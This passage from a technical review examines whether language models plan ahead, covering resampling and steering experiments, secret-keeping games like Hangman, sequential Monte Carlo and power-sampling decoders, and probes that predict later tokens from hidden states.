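Zur and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to predict the resampled outcome distribution, so random draws after the prefix did not limit these probes in the same way. Probes on the middle layers had the lowest errors. But the training and test positions came from the same texts. Outcome distributions mostly change smoothly along a text, so a test position often has nearby training positions with nearly the same distribution, and a probe could do well partly by identifying the stretch of text. The comparison probe on Gemma 2 2B had the same advantage, so the overlap affects the low errors themselves more than the gap between the two models. Gemma is also the smaller model, which could explain some of the gap.

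Zur and colleagues also tested whether steering still worked after the outcome had settled. They averaged the hidden states from 500 texts that ended in a chosen answer and subtracted the corresponding average for 500 texts that ended differently. They then added this steering vector while the model generated text. At each position in the base path, they sampled ten steered continuations and measured how much more often the chosen answer appeared with steering than without it.

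In the question about the price of a book, steering toward "3% profit" worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", and then almost stopped working. Across positions, the success of steering correlated at 0.57 with the probability of that answer without steering, with both measured on logarithmic scales. Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer before it has committed to an answer.

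This fits their results, but they tested steering on only four questions. The vector that best separated the answers also came from near the end of the text, where the answer had probably already appeared. It may have made the model more likely to name an answer without altering an early representation of it. Once "loss" is in the text, it can also influence every later token, and that influence may outweigh the added vector's.

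### Has the model picked a number?

An online debate about ChatGPT raised the same issue without any measurements. *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (Benzon, 2023) argued that the model has a loose plan when it begins a story, because its stories kept going through the same five stages. A commenter responded with a thought experiment in which someone asks ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100 and say only "Ready", then asks yes-or-no questions about the number. The question is whether the model has already chosen a number when it says "Ready".

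The commenter thought the model had not chosen a number in advance. The number would emerge during the questions, and different questions or random draws could lead to a different one. Another participant agreed, but thought storytelling was different because the model gets no further input. The commenter then changed the experiment so that the model writes both the questions and the answers. The other participant still thought the model had not chosen a number, except at temperature zero, but said it had something like a plan for the conversation.

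Benzon thought the plan was spread across the model's parameters. That could explain why the stories resemble each other, but the parameters are the same in every conversation, so they can't store a number that varies between conversations. Another commenter pointed out that the model reproduces the same internal values for the earlier text each time it adds a token, so any plan in those values persists even though the model has no separate memory. This answers the objection that the model starts from scratch at every token well, but those values still contain only what the prefix determines.

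Resampling can test part of this question, which one participant called unscientific because nobody could prove either side wrong as long as the answers stayed consistent. We can copy the conversation after "Ready", so that every copy has the same hidden states up to that point, and continue each copy separately. If some copies end with 37 and others with 62, those shared states did not hold a separate choice for each copy. If every copy ends with 37 whatever the questions, the number was settled at "Ready", but it is still unclear whether a hidden state represented it. Temperature zero doesn't guarantee this result, because different questions can still lead to different numbers.

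*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes twenty questions in a similar way. The model doesn't commit to one object and generates one only when it has to reveal it, so another run may name a different object that fits the same answers. The paper compares this to a set of possible objects in superposition, but cautions that this doesn't imply the model explicitly represents them.

Shkolnikov (*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, 2026) ran a version of the experiment on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When a later question asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, that option received about 99.9 percent of the answer probability. When Shkolnikov sampled a choice and left it in the conversation,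 the model's later preference matched it in about 99 percent of cases.

So these models could keep to a choice once it was in the text, but telling them to choose did not create a choice that differed between runs. Shkolnikov found that answers about a secret changed when no choice had been established, and almost never changed when one had. This changes how to read an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2026), who had interpreted similar changes as drift in the model's beliefs. A question about the secret also adds tokens to the prefix, so the answer reflects a new hidden state and not just the one at "DONE".

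In Hangman, the model has to keep a secret word while its opponent guesses letters. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, with 50 games per model and setting. After four turns they copied the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues so far. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the alternatives, without having leaked the secret earlier.

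| What the model could see | Consistent Hangman games, range across models |
|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12% |
| Visible conversation and all its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% |
| Visible conversation and a private note, rewritten at each turn | 76–100% |

In the lower two rows, the secret can be part of the prefix even though the opponent can't see it. A reasoning model, for instance, may write down a choice privately before replying. If the software then deletes that reasoning, the choice is no longer available in the next turn. Keeping the private reasoning helped less reliably in a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Qwen3-32B passed only 16 percent of those games with the reasoning and 12 percent without it.

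Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model that sees only the visible conversation cannot both leave its secret undetermined and answer consistently. If two conversations have the same text but different secrets, the model gives each possible reply the same probability in both, so it can't always be right when the correct replies differ. This rules out a secret that varies between conversations with identical text. But a model that always used "jazz" as its word could answer every question correctly without revealing it. The low Hangman scores are therefore a finding about these models and do not follow from the proof alone.

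### When a model's own text strengthens its direction

The Hangman models did better with access to text that they had written themselves. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that a model's own text also strengthens its apparent planning in ordinary generation. They treat a plan as an inference about the whole response s from the text so far, I:

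P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

P(s) reflects what the model learned in training about likely responses, and P(I | s) is how well a response fits the text so far. Yan and colleagues argue that a human-written prompt differs from the model's own style, so many responses remain plausible and P(s) has a large influence. As the model adds its own text, fewer responses fit. The plan shifts at first and then settles, which would explain why early hidden states predict distant tokens poorly.

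In a test of this, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses of adult heights, using greedy decoding and a different starting height for each sequence. A linear regression then predicted a guess from the hidden state eight tokens earlier, at the comma three guesses before it. As the sequences grew, the share of variance the regression explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and about 1.0 for Qwen.

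Greedy decoding makes each sequence a fixed function of its starting height, so random sampling doesn't limit how well later guesses can be predicted here. But later guesses may have become easier to predict from the earlier numbers alone, for example if the sequences began to repeat. A regression on the written numbers would help check this. The reported values also measure how well the regression fits 69 sequences using thousands of hidden-state values, so they may overstate how well it would predict new sequences.

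In another experiment, the models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, then continued a list made up only of 64 numbers they had generated themselves. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the original list and 9.4 after its own. The bias also shrank significantly for means of 0 and 50, but it grew for means of 30 and −30. None of Qwen's differences were significant. The evidence for an effect of self-written text is therefore mixed. A running estimate like the one in the coin-toss example could also explain why predictions improve as more numbers appear.

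### Different computations behind the same curve

Resampling depends only on a model's next-token probabilities, and different computations can produce the same probabilities. For example, two models with identical curves could both continue the ten-step argument with probability 0.92. One gets this number from a lookup table. The other represents A at the end of the prompt and uses that representation to keep the probability of "However" down to 0.08. We could not tell them apart with any number of continuations, even though only the second has lookahead.

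The curve still limits what a hidden state could contain. If two answers are equally likely at the end of the prompt and one becomes certain at token 34, no state at the end of the prompt could have determined which answer would appear, though it might have represented both. If one answer is already nearly certain at the end of the prompt, that is a good place to look for a representation of it. If researchers found and removed that representation, resampling could help distinguish the two imagined models, because only the model that relied on it would write "However" more often.

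## Sequential Monte Carlo and decoders that look ahead

In any model that fits its training text well, the next-token probabilities already reflect what is likely to come later. A decoder can add its own lookahead by generating many partial texts at once and keeping those that seem likely to reach a target.

### What next-token probabilities must contain

Suppose that after "Someone who handles financial records is", 60 percent of texts continue with "an accountant", 10 percent with "an auditor" and 30 percent with "a bookkeeper". A model that matches these texts must give "an" a probability of 0.7, the total for "an accountant" and "an auditor". The probability of "an" therefore depends on the words that could follow it.

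Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove a general version of this. They start from a model that scores whole texts. Each token v after a prefix x adds an immediate score r(x, v), and the probability of a text is proportional to the exponential of its total score. A model that writes one token at a time produces exactly the same distribution over texts if its score for each token is

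q(x, v) = r(x, v) + V(xv)

V(xv) = log Σ exp(total of r over the remaining tokens), where the sum runs over all ways of finishing the text after xv

When v is the end marker, there is nothing left to write and q equals r.

This follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability of v after x is the total probability of all texts that start with xv, divided by the total for all texts that start with x. Every text that starts with xv shares the contribution of x and the factor exp(r(x, v)). Factoring these out leaves a sum over all possible endings, which is exp(V(xv)). So the probability of v is proportional to exp(r(x, v) + V(xv)), which is what a softmax over the scores q gives.

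The same distribution can be written with different choices of r and V, so V may not correspond to a component inside a network. If the whole score of a text is assigned to its last token, r is zero at every earlier token and V alone determines the probabilities of those tokens. If r(x, v) is instead the log probability of v after x, the probabilities of the endings always sum to one and V is zero everywhere. A model could also learn the 0.7 for "an" by counting how often "an" follows similar prefixes, without representing "accountant". Its probabilities would still have statistical lookahead, meaning that they reflect later text, whatever computation produced them.

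The proof by Blondel and colleagues concerns an ideal model in which q can be any function. It leaves out errors from training and from the limits of a real network, which has to estimate V from the prefix alone. Their experiments used synthetic models with vocabularies and texts small enough to calculate every sum exactly. A transformer that scored whole texts and one that predicted the next token reached the same minimum loss.

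Blondel and colleagues use the result to answer Bachmann and Nagarajan, who argued in 2024 that training on next-token prediction is inherently short-sighted. They reply that the training objective has the right optimum, so failures of planning must come from the difficulty of reaching it. This is a good reply to the claim that next-token prediction rules out lookahead in principle, but it leaves open how close any particular model comes to the optimum.

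### Texts selected because of their ending

To see what text written toward a target would look like, we can restrict the model distribution to texts that end in A. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token v becomes

p(v | prefix, A) = p(v | prefix) × p(A | prefix, v) / p(A | prefix)

Each token's new probability is its ordinary probability times the probability of answer A after that token, divided by the probability of A before it. A token's probability therefore rises if the token makes A more likely and falls if it makes A less likely.

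In the ten-step example under plain sampling, continuing the argument at the first step raises the probability of A from 0.434 to 0.472. Among texts that end in A, the probability of continuing is 0.92 × 0.472 / 0.434 = 1. Collecting only these texts leaves out the ones in which the program wrote "However", so someone who studied the collection might wrongly conclude that the model avoids the word in order to reach A.

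The three-step majority vote, in which each step leans toward A with probability 0.6, is a more realistic example. Among texts that end in A, the first step leans toward A 78 percent of the time. When the first step in these texts leans toward B, the next two always lean toward A, although the program produces two steps in a row that lean toward A only 36 percent of the time. These texts look as if the writer noticed a wrong turn and corrected it. Searching a model's output for striking examples of foresight selects texts in the same way.

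Reading the selected texts more closely doesn't help us tell whether they came from the model distribution or from a sampler that targets A. The evidence from a text is its probability under the sampler divided by its probability under the model, which is the product of the factors p(A | prefix, v) / p(A | prefix) along the text. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product is 1 / p(A | prompt) for any text that ends in A, or 2.3 in the ten-step example. This would be true even of thousands of texts with different wording, so no text that ends in A is better evidence of targeting than another. The useful evidence is how often A appears when we count every text.

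### How sequential Monte Carlo works

The formula for p(v | prefix, A) can also be used for decoding. If we knew the answer probability after every possible token, we could draw each token from the formula and always end in A. Usually we don't know it, and estimating it by plain resampling fails when A is so rare that no continuation reaches it. Sequential Monte Carlo gets around this by using a population of partial texts, called particles.

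The method aims to sample each complete text s with probability p(s)φ(s)/Z, where p is the model distribution, φ is a score for complete texts and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If φ is 1 for texts that end in A and 0 for all others, Z is the answer probability at the prompt. The method also uses a twist function ψ, which estimates how well a partial text's continuations will score under φ. Each step updates K partial texts as follows.

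1. **Propose.** Extend every partial text x by one token v, drawn from a proposal distribution g. This can be the model's own next-token distribution or any other that gives a chance to every token the target needs.
2. **Weight.** Give each extended text the weight [p(v | x) / g(v | x)] × [ψ(xv) / ψ(x)]. The first ratio corrects for drawing from g instead of p. The second raises the weight of texts whose prospects have improved. The empty text has ψ = 1, and at the last token φ takes the place of ψ(xv).
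3. **Resample.** Draw K texts from the current population with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising texts may be copied several times, and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. **Estimate the normalizing constant.** Average the K weights from this step. The product of these averages over all steps is the estimate of Z.

Suppose the ten-step argument is extended to 100 steps, so that about one in 4,200 plain samples ends in A. With 1,000 plain samples, there is a 79 percent chance that none end in A. Sequential Monte Carlo can instead use 1,000 partial texts, with the model as the proposal and a twist function that is 1 for texts without a departure and 0 for the rest. At each step, about 80 texts depart and get a weight of zero, and copies of the others replace them. The average weight at each step is about 0.92, so the product over all steps is about 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024, with a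 standard error of roughly 9 percent of that value. All 1,000 finished texts end in A. The program that proposes the tokens still has only its two fixed probabilities, so all of the lookahead comes from the sampler.

Many versions resample only when the weights become uneven. They measure this with the effective sample size, 1 / ΣW², where the weights W sum to one. It equals K when all weights are the same and falls to 1 when a single text has all the weight.

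Sequential Monte Carlo doesn't always involve lookahead. In *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposes several tokens at a time for each partial text. The method then weights each partial text by the ratio of a large model's probability for those tokens to the small model's. The target is the large model's ordinary distribution, so the method adds no preference for one ending over another. With Llama models of 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, Emara and colleagues generated text 5.2 times as fast as with ordinary decoding. Accuracy stayed within 3 percent of the large model's across their benchmarks.

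### Optimal and learned twist functions

The best possible twist function averages φ over everything that could follow the partial text:

ψ*(x) = Σ p(c | x) φ(xc), where the sum runs over all continuations c

If φ marks texts that end in A, ψ*(x) is the answer probability at x, so the averaging identity applies to it. If the proposal is also proportional to p(v | x) ψ*(xv), the sampler draws each token from p(v | prefix, A). Every text it produces then ends in A, so it needs to keep only one partial text.

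With a worse twist function, the sampler spends more computation on texts that don't reach the target. Its estimate of Z is still correct on average, as long as the twist function never gives a score of zero to a partial text that could reach the target, but any single estimate may be far off.

Calculating ψ* exactly would mean summing over all continuations. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to approximate ψ*. Their method, contrastive twist learning, raises the scores of partial texts taken from complete texts that meet the target. It lowers the scores of partial texts that the model and the current twist function together make too likely. They compared it with three existing ways to learn a twist function, including FUDGE, which trains a classifier to predict from a partial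 text whether the finished text will meet the target.

In one experiment, a 33-million-parameter model continued the words "Once upon a time, there was a", and the goal was to sample stories that a classifier rated as toxic with a probability above 99 percent. Finding one such story by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Weighting complete stories without resampling generally found none. Resampling with a learned twist function came close to the target distribution, but only with a large population. When the twist function also guided the choice of each token, the population could be smaller by orders of magnitude, and resampling made no further difference.

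Zhao and colleagues also show how to check whether a sampler has come close to its target, using two bounds on log Z:

- **The lower bound** is the average logarithm of the estimate of Z over ordinary runs. It can't exceed log Z, because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average.
- **The upper bound** needs one text known to come from the target distribution. The sampler runs with this text planted in the population, and the text survives every resampling step. The average logarithm of the estimate is then at least log Z.

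The gap between the bounds limits the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the sampler's output distribution and the target distribution. Both bounds approach log Z as the population grows. In simulations, a researcher can easily get the planted text by letting the model write a text and then treating its ending as the target.

The infilling experiment, which used this trick, comes closest to lookahead. The story model wrote 25 tokens, and the last 10 became the target. A sampler given those 10 tokens then had to write 15 tokens leading up to them. Averaged over 2,000 endings, the contrastive method's KL divergence was 23.9 from the sampler to the target distribution and 8.9 in the other direction. The best method, which trained a sampler directly and used no twist function, had 13.3 and 4.9. When the target was a one-star review and the model was GPT-2 Medium, the contrastive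 method had only 0.55 and 0.47. Preparing for an exact ending was evidently much harder than writing in a general tone, even when the network received the ending as an input. But these networks were very small even for 2024, so the results are weak evidence about what current models could do.

### The power distribution

Some samplers look ahead without aiming for a particular answer. They target the power distribution, the globally normalized counterpart of temperature sampling, which raises the probability of each whole text to a power α. Suppose a text starts with X (probability 0.4) or Y (0.6). X has one possible continuation, and Y has three equally likely ones. With α = 2, temperature sampling favors Y as the first token but the power distribution favors X, a disagreement like the one in the "Yes indeed" example. The table shows why.

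| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Model probability squared | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Chance at temperature 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Sum of squared continuation probabilities | 1 | 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 |
| Product of the two squared terms | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Chance under the power distribution | 57% | 43% |

Karan and Du explain the difference as a sum of powers against a power of sums. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete text and then adds up the texts that share a first token. Temperature sampling adds up the texts first and squares the total. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the two are related at every token by a single factor:

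power weight of v = p(v | x)^α × Σ p(c | xv)^α, where the sum runs over all continuations c

Without the sum, this is the weight of v at temperature 1/α. The sum equals 1 if only one continuation is possible and gets smaller as the probability spreads over more of them. The power distribution therefore favors tokens after which the model's probability is concentrated on a few continuations. At the last token there is nothing left to continue, so the two methods agree.

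### Three ways to sample from it

Calculating the factor exactly would again mean summing over every continuation, so researchers approximate the power distribution. Karan and Du used a form of Metropolis–Hastings that revises one text again and again:

1. Extend the text by 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)^α × g(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × g(new | old)]), where g is the probability of proposing one version from the other. Otherwise keep the old version.
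4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next 192 tokens.

They tested the method on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and other benchmarks, with α = 4 and a limit of 3,072 tokens. They compared it with versions of the same models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
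|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

A lower temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement, giving 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Only the remaining 5.8 points could come from taking later tokens into account. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding.

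Sequential Monte Carlo can do the same job faster. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 texts in parallel, drawing their tokens at temperature 1/α. The paper proves that, among proposals that don't use future tokens, this is the only one for which the weight at each step doesn't depend on the token drawn. The weight is then Σ p(v | x)^α, the total that ordinary temperature sampling divides by at each step, so multiplying by it undoes local normalization.

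In the example with X and Y, the lookahead comes from resampling. Of 1,000 texts drawn at temperature 0.5, about 308 start with X and 692 with Y, and all have the same weight after the first token. At the second token, the texts with X have a weight of 1 and those with Y have a weight of 1/3, so the Y texts now count as only about 231. Resampling raises the share of X to 308 / (308 + 231), or 57 percent. Each first token was drawn without taking the second into account, and the sampler changed the mix afterward based on what each first token led to.

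Every 64 tokens, Azizi and colleagues resampled if the effective sample size had fallen below 32. They also raised the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, so that early differences in confidence wouldn't eliminate most of the texts. They report the following accuracy and running time for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The time for *Scalable Power Sampling* is the general range given in that paper.

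| Method | Accuracy | Time relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | 1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 1.0 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 74.8% | 18.2 |
| *Scalable Power Sampling* | 75.8% | 2.5–3.5 |
| *Power-SMC* | 76.1% | 1.5 |

In a separate test on the same benchmark, turning off resampling lowered the accuracy of *Power-SMC* from 76.2 to 72.6 percent. The sampler still chose its final text according to the accumulated weights, but it could no longer drop weak texts early and use the computation for better ones.

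Ji and colleagues' decoder looks ahead more literally. It takes the eight most promising candidates for the next piece of text, generates eight trial continuations for each, and uses the probabilities of these trials to estimate the factor for future text. Because a ratio of noisy estimates is biased, they apply the jackknife correction, which makes the bias shrink with the square of the number of trials. Leaving it out lowered their results by 4.3 percent on average. Power sampling helped much less with DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, whose score on MATH500 rose only from 49.2 to 50.2 percent.

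Zhou and colleagues tested all of these approaches on five models, using their own implementations of the methods from Azizi and colleagues and Ji and colleagues. They also changed Karan and Du's sampler so that it usually rewrites from places where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. The changed version did best in most comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it scored 71.9 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for rewriting from random positions and 62.3 percent for a low temperature alone. But looking ahead made almost no difference for the same model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the model scored 30.2 percent with the new sampler and 29.5 percent with a low temperature.

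Jumps in uncertainty could also help locate the forks that resampling is meant to find. Zhou and colleagues rewrote solutions to MATH500 problems 16 times from each of several positions. When they started from the largest jumps, the number of distinct final answers was 63 percent of the number of rewrites, compared with 47 percent for the smallest jumps. The difference is modest, since rewriting from the smallest jumps also changed many answers.

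### When power sampling makes answers worse

The power distribution favors individual texts that are likely, so it can lower the probability of an answer that many different texts support. Suppose that, in the example with X and Y, the three texts that start with Y all give the correct answer in different words, and the text that starts with X gives a wrong one. The correct answer has a probability of 60 percent under the model distribution, 43 percent with α = 2, and 16 percent with α = 4.

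In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) studied this problem in systems that write several solutions and take a vote. They sampled eight solutions per task from three models on three benchmarks covering programming, mathematics and physics. They compared an ordinary vote with one that weighted each solution by the cube of its probability, which is how the power distribution with α = 4 reweights samples from the model. The weighted vote did worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 18.5 points, for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 34.1 to 15.7 percent, which was lower than the 21.5 percent from always taking the first solution.

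In one case that Yang, Sun and Ma examined closely, the weighting increased the average share of correct texts from 43.3 to 46.4 percent, yet the vote got worse. This can happen because the result of a vote also depends on the share of the strongest wrong answer. For example, a correct answer could rise from 45 to 48 percent and still lose if one wrong answer rose from 20 to 52 percent. On average, the correct answer went from leading the strongest wrong answer by 13 points to trailing it by 7.

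They also point out that the same exponent has very different effects on different problems. If eight texts have similar probabilities, cubing them changes little, but if one text is far more likely than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight. They instead weight texts by rank and limit the advantage of the top ones. This method beat the ordinary vote in five of the nine combinations, tied in one, and never lost by more than about one point.

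These experiments reweighted eight ordinary samples and drew no new texts from the power distribution. With so few texts, the weighted samples can approximate that distribution poorly, which may explain some of the losses. Yang, Sun and Ma compared a weighted vote with repeated runs of *Power-SMC* on 1,118 questions, and the two gave the same answer 99.55 percent of the time. But the weighted texts in that test came from a run of *Power-SMC*, and about 91 percent of the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how well eight ordinary samples approximate the power distribution on hard problems.

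A decoder of this kind favors texts to which the model assigns high probability, whether or not their answers are right. If a system suspected of lookahead uses such a decoder, its output can favor early tokens because of what follows them, even when the model's own next-token probabilities don't.

### Moving the lookahead into the model

Reinforcement learning can give a model the lookahead that these samplers add from outside. Developers commonly train a model to earn a high reward, with a KL divergence penalty that keeps it close to the original model. Blondel and colleagues note that the ideal result gives each text s a probability proportional to p(s) × exp(R(s)), where p is the original model distribution and R is the reward. A sequential Monte Carlo sampler with φ = exp(R) targets the same distribution, but the ideal trained model generates text from it one token at a time without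 that sampler.

Suppose we train the ten-step program with a reward that makes texts ending in A ten times as heavy. In the ideal result, the probability of A rises from 43 to 88 percent. The probability of departing at the first step falls from 8 to 1.6 percent, and at the tenth step, after nine continuations, it is 0.9 percent. After a departure, the text can no longer end in A, and the probability goes back to 8 percent. The trained program writes "However" less often from the start because of where the text would end, and plain sampling is enough to show this.

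But a lookup table could provide all of these numbers without representing A. Like plain resampling, sequential Monte Carlo uses only a model's probabilities, so it can't distinguish such a table from a program that represents A from the beginning.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo can still make a search for lookahead more precise. For a rare target, it can estimate an answer probability that plain resampling would put at zero. A good twist function also gives an estimate at every prefix without generating new continuations each time. A probe can estimate the same quantity from hidden states, as Zur and colleagues' probes did for resampled answers. If a simple probe did as well as a good twist function at an early position, the hidden states there would contain, in an accessible form, the information needed to steer a sampler toward the target. The papers on twisted and power sampling aim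 to improve sampling, so comparing hidden states against twist functions is an inference from their mathematics. Even a perfect match would not show whether the model uses that information when it writes the next token.

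## Predicting later tokens from hidden states

Many claims that language models plan ahead rest on probes that predict a later token from an earlier hidden state. Because some tokens are easy to predict from the text alone, a probe's success is weak evidence of planning until it is compared with predictors that don't use the hidden state.

### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for the token k steps ahead, a researcher has the model continue many texts and saves its hidden states. Each hidden state h becomes a training example, and its label is the token that the model wrote k places later. With k = 1 this is just the next token, which the model has to predict anyway, so only larger values of k bear on lookahead. The most common probe is linear:

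P(v) = exp(w(v) · h + b(v)) / Σ exp(w(u) · h + b(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u

Each token v has its own constant b(v) and weights w(v), with one weight for every number in h. Training adjusts these, but not the language model, to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log P(v) for the correct token v. Researchers usually train a separate probe for every layer and every value of k.

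They then score the probe on new texts. Accuracy is the share of cases in which its top guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share in which the correct token is among its five likeliest. Cross-entropy is a more sensitive score, because a probe can raise the probability of the correct token without ranking it first. If Y is the later token and the logarithms are in base 2, then on average

H(Y) − cross-entropy ≤ I(h; Y) ≤ I(prefix; Y)

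H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the uncertainty about Y when we know only how common each token is. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A probe can fail to extract information from the hidden state h but can't add any, and h can't contain information about Y that the prefix lacks.

### What a probe has to beat

The simplest baseline is token frequency. A predictor that guesses only the most common tokens, such as a comma or "the", will often be right without using the text.

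Another baseline trains the same probe on labels shuffled at random among the training examples. On new texts, this probe should predict no better than a guess based on token frequencies. If it does better, the evaluation probably has a mistake. Its score on the training texts shows how much it can memorize. That matters because a linear probe over a whole vocabulary can have hundreds of millions of weights, and *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing labels.

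The most important baseline is a predictor that sees only the text, such as a table of counts or a small network that reads the same prefix. An ideal predictor of this kind would do at least as well as any probe, so the useful comparison is with a limited one. If a simple probe beats the limited predictor, the language model has already done some of the computation needed to predict the later token.

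Hanna and Ameisen's example of predictability without planning, a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, shows why the text-only baseline is essential. Suppose each text counts up in twos from a random starting point, and 100 different numbers are equally common. After "6", the hidden state needs to contain only the number 6 for a probe to learn that the number three steps ahead is 12.

| Predictor | Accuracy three steps ahead |
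|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 100% |
| Token frequencies | 1% |
| Same probe with shuffled labels | about 1% |
| Table from the last number to the later one | 100% |

The probe beats two of the baselines by 99 points and would at any distance. Only the table shows that the probe needed no more than the last number in the text.

For longer stretches of text, *ParaScopes* (2025) tries to decode a model's upcoming paragraph from its activations. It compares the result with what the model writes from a blank context and with what it writes after seeing the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph. The decoder's performance can then be expressed as the number of real tokens the model would need to see to do equally well, such as five.

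### Early results with Future Lens

In 2023, *Future Lens* tested how much a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, contains about the tokens after the next one. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the question was whether the state at "in" already contains "York".

The researchers trained linear probes on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They also moved the hidden state from "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and let the model continue. The most successful version used ten artificial prompt vectors, trained to bring out whatever the state contained. When the researchers tested this version on "York", they also gave the model the preceding token, "New".

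The trained prompt predicted the token two steps ahead with more than 48 percent accuracy when given hidden states from the middle layers. A bigram table, which records how often one token follows another, got 20.1 percent. The linear probes were less accurate than the trained prompt.

The table is a reasonable check on how much "New" alone reveals about "York". It is a weak text-only baseline for everything else, because the hidden state could draw on an average of 535 earlier tokens. The test also included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token of the real text correctly, and these are likely to be in easier passages. Accuracy depended heavily on how confident the model was about its next token:

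| Model's confidence | Accuracy two steps ahead |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

The more recent *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies the linear method to a case where lookahead would be immediately useful, the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the word that follows. In late layers, the state at the position where the model chooses the article contained a forecast of the following word, which the researchers compared with forecasts for random tokens. They kept only cases in which the model's top predictions matched both the article and the word after it, so this result also comes from relatively predictable text.

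### Predictable text and farsighted probes

Comparisons between models have the same problem. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two versions of Llama 2 7B, a raw text predictor and a model tuned on human feedback. The probes predicted the tokens two, three and four steps ahead from layer 28 of 32. They were more accurate for the tuned model, which might suggest that tuning taught it to look further ahead.

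Li and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the tuned model writes more predictable text. When the tuned models they studied continued their own text, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the raw models. If the steps were independent, four tokens in a row would all be the most likely ones about 66 percent of the time at a probability of 0.9 (0.9⁴), and 24 percent of the time at 0.7. A probe that could predict only the most likely continuation would therefore appear to predict much further ahead on the tuned model.

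They also trained probes on one model's hidden states to predict the other model's text. The raw model's states predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's states predicted the raw model's. We would expect this if the tuned model's text is easier to predict, but it is hard to explain if the tuned model's states contain more foresight in general.

Li and colleagues still think that tuned models work from an implicit blueprint. They sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and adjusted top-p so that base and tuned models produced a similar variety of phrases. In the tuned model's responses, the most common run of ten words or tokens appeared in 60 percent of the samples on average. These repeated passages often came in the same order, with more varied text between them. But this shows only that the prompt makes certain passages likely, which can happen without the model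 representing them in advance.

For a fair comparison, the probes for both models should predict the same text, and the researcher should subtract a text-only predictor's score on that text from each probe's score. A simpler way to keep predictable passages from dominating the average is to group positions by the model's confidence, as *Future Lens* does.

### Ordinary text at a distance of eight tokens

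Ma and Rui measured how quickly hidden states become less predictive of later tokens in general text. They had three large open models continue 1,200 sequences from the Pile with greedy decoding, then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the sequences and tested them on the other 200. Top-5 accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from token frequencies, at any layer of any model.

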